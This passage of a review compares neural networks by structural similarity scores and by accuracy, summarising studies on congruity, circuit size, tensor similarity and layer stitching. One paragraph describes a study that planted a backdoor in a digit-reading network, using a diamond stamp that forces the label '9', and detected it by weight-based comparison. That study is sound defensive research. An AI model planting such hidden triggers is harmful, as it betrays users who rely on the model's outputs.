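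These experiments show that the two networks respond differently to changes in their weights, as in the study by Braun and colleagues. The experiments can't show a difference on new inputs, because the networks already agree on every pixel. Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured features should make it harder to generalize, create and keep learning, but they did not test this directly by training the two skull networks on a second picture to see which learned it faster.

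Their evidence for language models is weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it handled the two cases differently, but an accuracy test with enough kinds of objects would have found the difference too, since it shows up in the answers.

### Networks whose computation is known

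A comparison method is hard to judge when nobody knows what the networks compute. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by building transformers by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list first and two that count, and built 100 networks for each algorithm, with varied designs and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy was little help in telling which algorithm a network used.

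The method tests whether two networks share an explanation without identifying it. It first changes parts of one network that don't affect its answers, to produce a variant that works the same way. It then uses a similarity score based on linear mappings to check whether the variant's features are closer to the original's or to the other network's. If the two networks work alike, each should be closer about half the time. The method's final score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the original is always closer.

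Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflects how closely two algorithms are related. This is good evidence that representational similarity can reveal something that accuracy misses. But the evidence comes from comparing groups of variants, and a single CKA value between two networks might be less informative.

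Sun and Toneva also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task differently. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This test is less convincing, because any other difference between GPT-2 and Pythia could produce the same result. To use the method, researchers must also already know which parts of a model matter for the task.

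In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured internal differences by intervening in the network. They ran a model on one input but replaced the outputs of a few components with those from a second input. If the answer switched to the one that fit the second input, those components carried the relevant information. The circuit size is the smallest number of components for which this works more than, say, 90% of the time. They compared two training runs of one language model that differed only in their random start. One run had a circuit size of one attention head and an accuracy of 99%, while the other had a circuit size of five heads and an accuracy of 97%.

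A small change in the weights can change the circuit size, because a head that works 91% of the time counts and one that works 89% of the time doesn't. When He and colleagues simulated estimates from 100 prompts, the estimates supported false claims close to the threshold 38% of the time. Circuits of different sizes may also implement the same algorithm, since five heads in one circuit might share the work that one head does in another.

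The paper derives how many trials a reliable claim requires. If $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false claim, the average number is at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*},$$

where $D^*$ is the information per trial that separates the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With a risk of 5% and 0.01 nats per trial, that is about 300 trials. If $D^*$ is zero, no number is enough. He and colleagues give an example with two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow the same probabilities for every input. Tests of inputs and outputs can never tell them apart, but recording one hidden unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

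### The case for accuracy

Despite these gaps, accuracy meets the four conditions for a comparison better than any structural score in use. Rewriting a network without changing its outputs leaves its accuracy unchanged. Accuracy is the share of right answers, which means the same for a small convolutional network and a large transformer. It is easy to test two networks on the same examples, and guessing provides a baseline. The labels also come from outside the network, so accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's theory of what a layer should contain.

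Structural scores have no such standard, so researchers often validate them against accuracy. Ma and colleagues, for example, pointed out that more accurate networks usually concentrate more on the object. Khandait and Gerken explain that two of ReSi's tests also use differences in accuracy or outputs as the standard, each across the 45 possible pairs of ten training runs of one design. Bo and colleagues likewise judged similarity measures by how well they tracked behaviour.

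Checking whether a score tracks accuracy is a reasonable first test, since a score that didn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one would be suspect. A score that tracks accuracy can also substitute for it when labels are missing or expensive. But the reasoning becomes circular when researchers trust a score because it tracks accuracy, then present it as showing something that accuracy leaves out. If the two agreed perfectly, the score would add no information beyond accuracy. Where they disagree, the score might be detecting something new or might be wrong, and the correlation can't show which.

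Even a correlation with some other outcome may add nothing. Suppose that a structural score has a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy, and that accuracy has a correlation of 0.75 with performance on a new task. The score will then have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$ with the new task if accuracy is the only link between them. To find out whether it contributes anything, we can calculate the partial correlation, which removes the part that accuracy explains:

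$$r_{SY\cdot A} = \frac{r_{SY}-r_{SA}\,r_{YA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SA}^2)(1-r_{YA}^2)}}.$$

Here $S$ is the score, $A$ is accuracy and $Y$ is performance on the new task. With $r_{SY}=0.6$, the result is zero. If $r_{SY}$ were 0.7, the result would be 0.25, a modest contribution.

### Tests among equally accurate models

A more direct approach is to choose models with the same accuracy, compute the structural score, and only then measure how often the models fail on unusual inputs, how well they transfer to a new task, or how they react to an intervention. Matching their accuracy requires a large test set. An accuracy of 90% measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so two models with equal scores may differ in true accuracy.

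The digit networks of Braun and colleagues come close to such a test. The networks produced identical outputs but reacted differently when noise was added to their weights, which shows that there is a difference for a structural score to detect. But the researchers knew how they had rewritten each network, and they did not test whether a score such as CKA could have predicted which ones were fragile. Sun and Toneva did use a score to identify algorithms among networks of similar accuracy, but they did not predict where the networks would fail.

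In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) tested whether comparing networks could reveal a hidden fault. They trained a network to read house numbers, then continued training with 10% of the images stamped with a small black diamond and labeled "9". The network learned this backdoor, a rule that takes effect only when the diamond is present. Comparing the network before and after the change on clean images, those without the diamond, did not reveal the backdoor. Their own score, tensor similarity, detected it and traced it to the "9" output.

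Tensor similarity is computed from the weights alone. It requires networks that multiply pairs of weighted sums instead of using ReLU, which makes every output a polynomial of the inputs. The average agreement between two such networks on inputs drawn from a normal distribution then has an exact formula. The score is 1 only if the two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor. Tensor similarity can therefore find faults that an accuracy test on clean images misses, but it ignores differences between hidden layers that don't change the function. It also doesn't work on standard transformers or convolutional networks.

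*Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) provides the closest evidence on transferring parts between networks. Lin and colleagues trained a program to predict how similar two layers' features are, using only the weights that lead up to each layer. Its predictions helped to choose which layers to stitch together in networks it had not seen before, although it had never been trained on stitching results. This suggests that similarity helps to identify which parts fit together. But the paper did not match the networks on accuracy, so some of the chosen layers may have worked well because they came from better networks. Choosing layers by their networks' accuracy alone would show how much of the benefit comes from accuracy.
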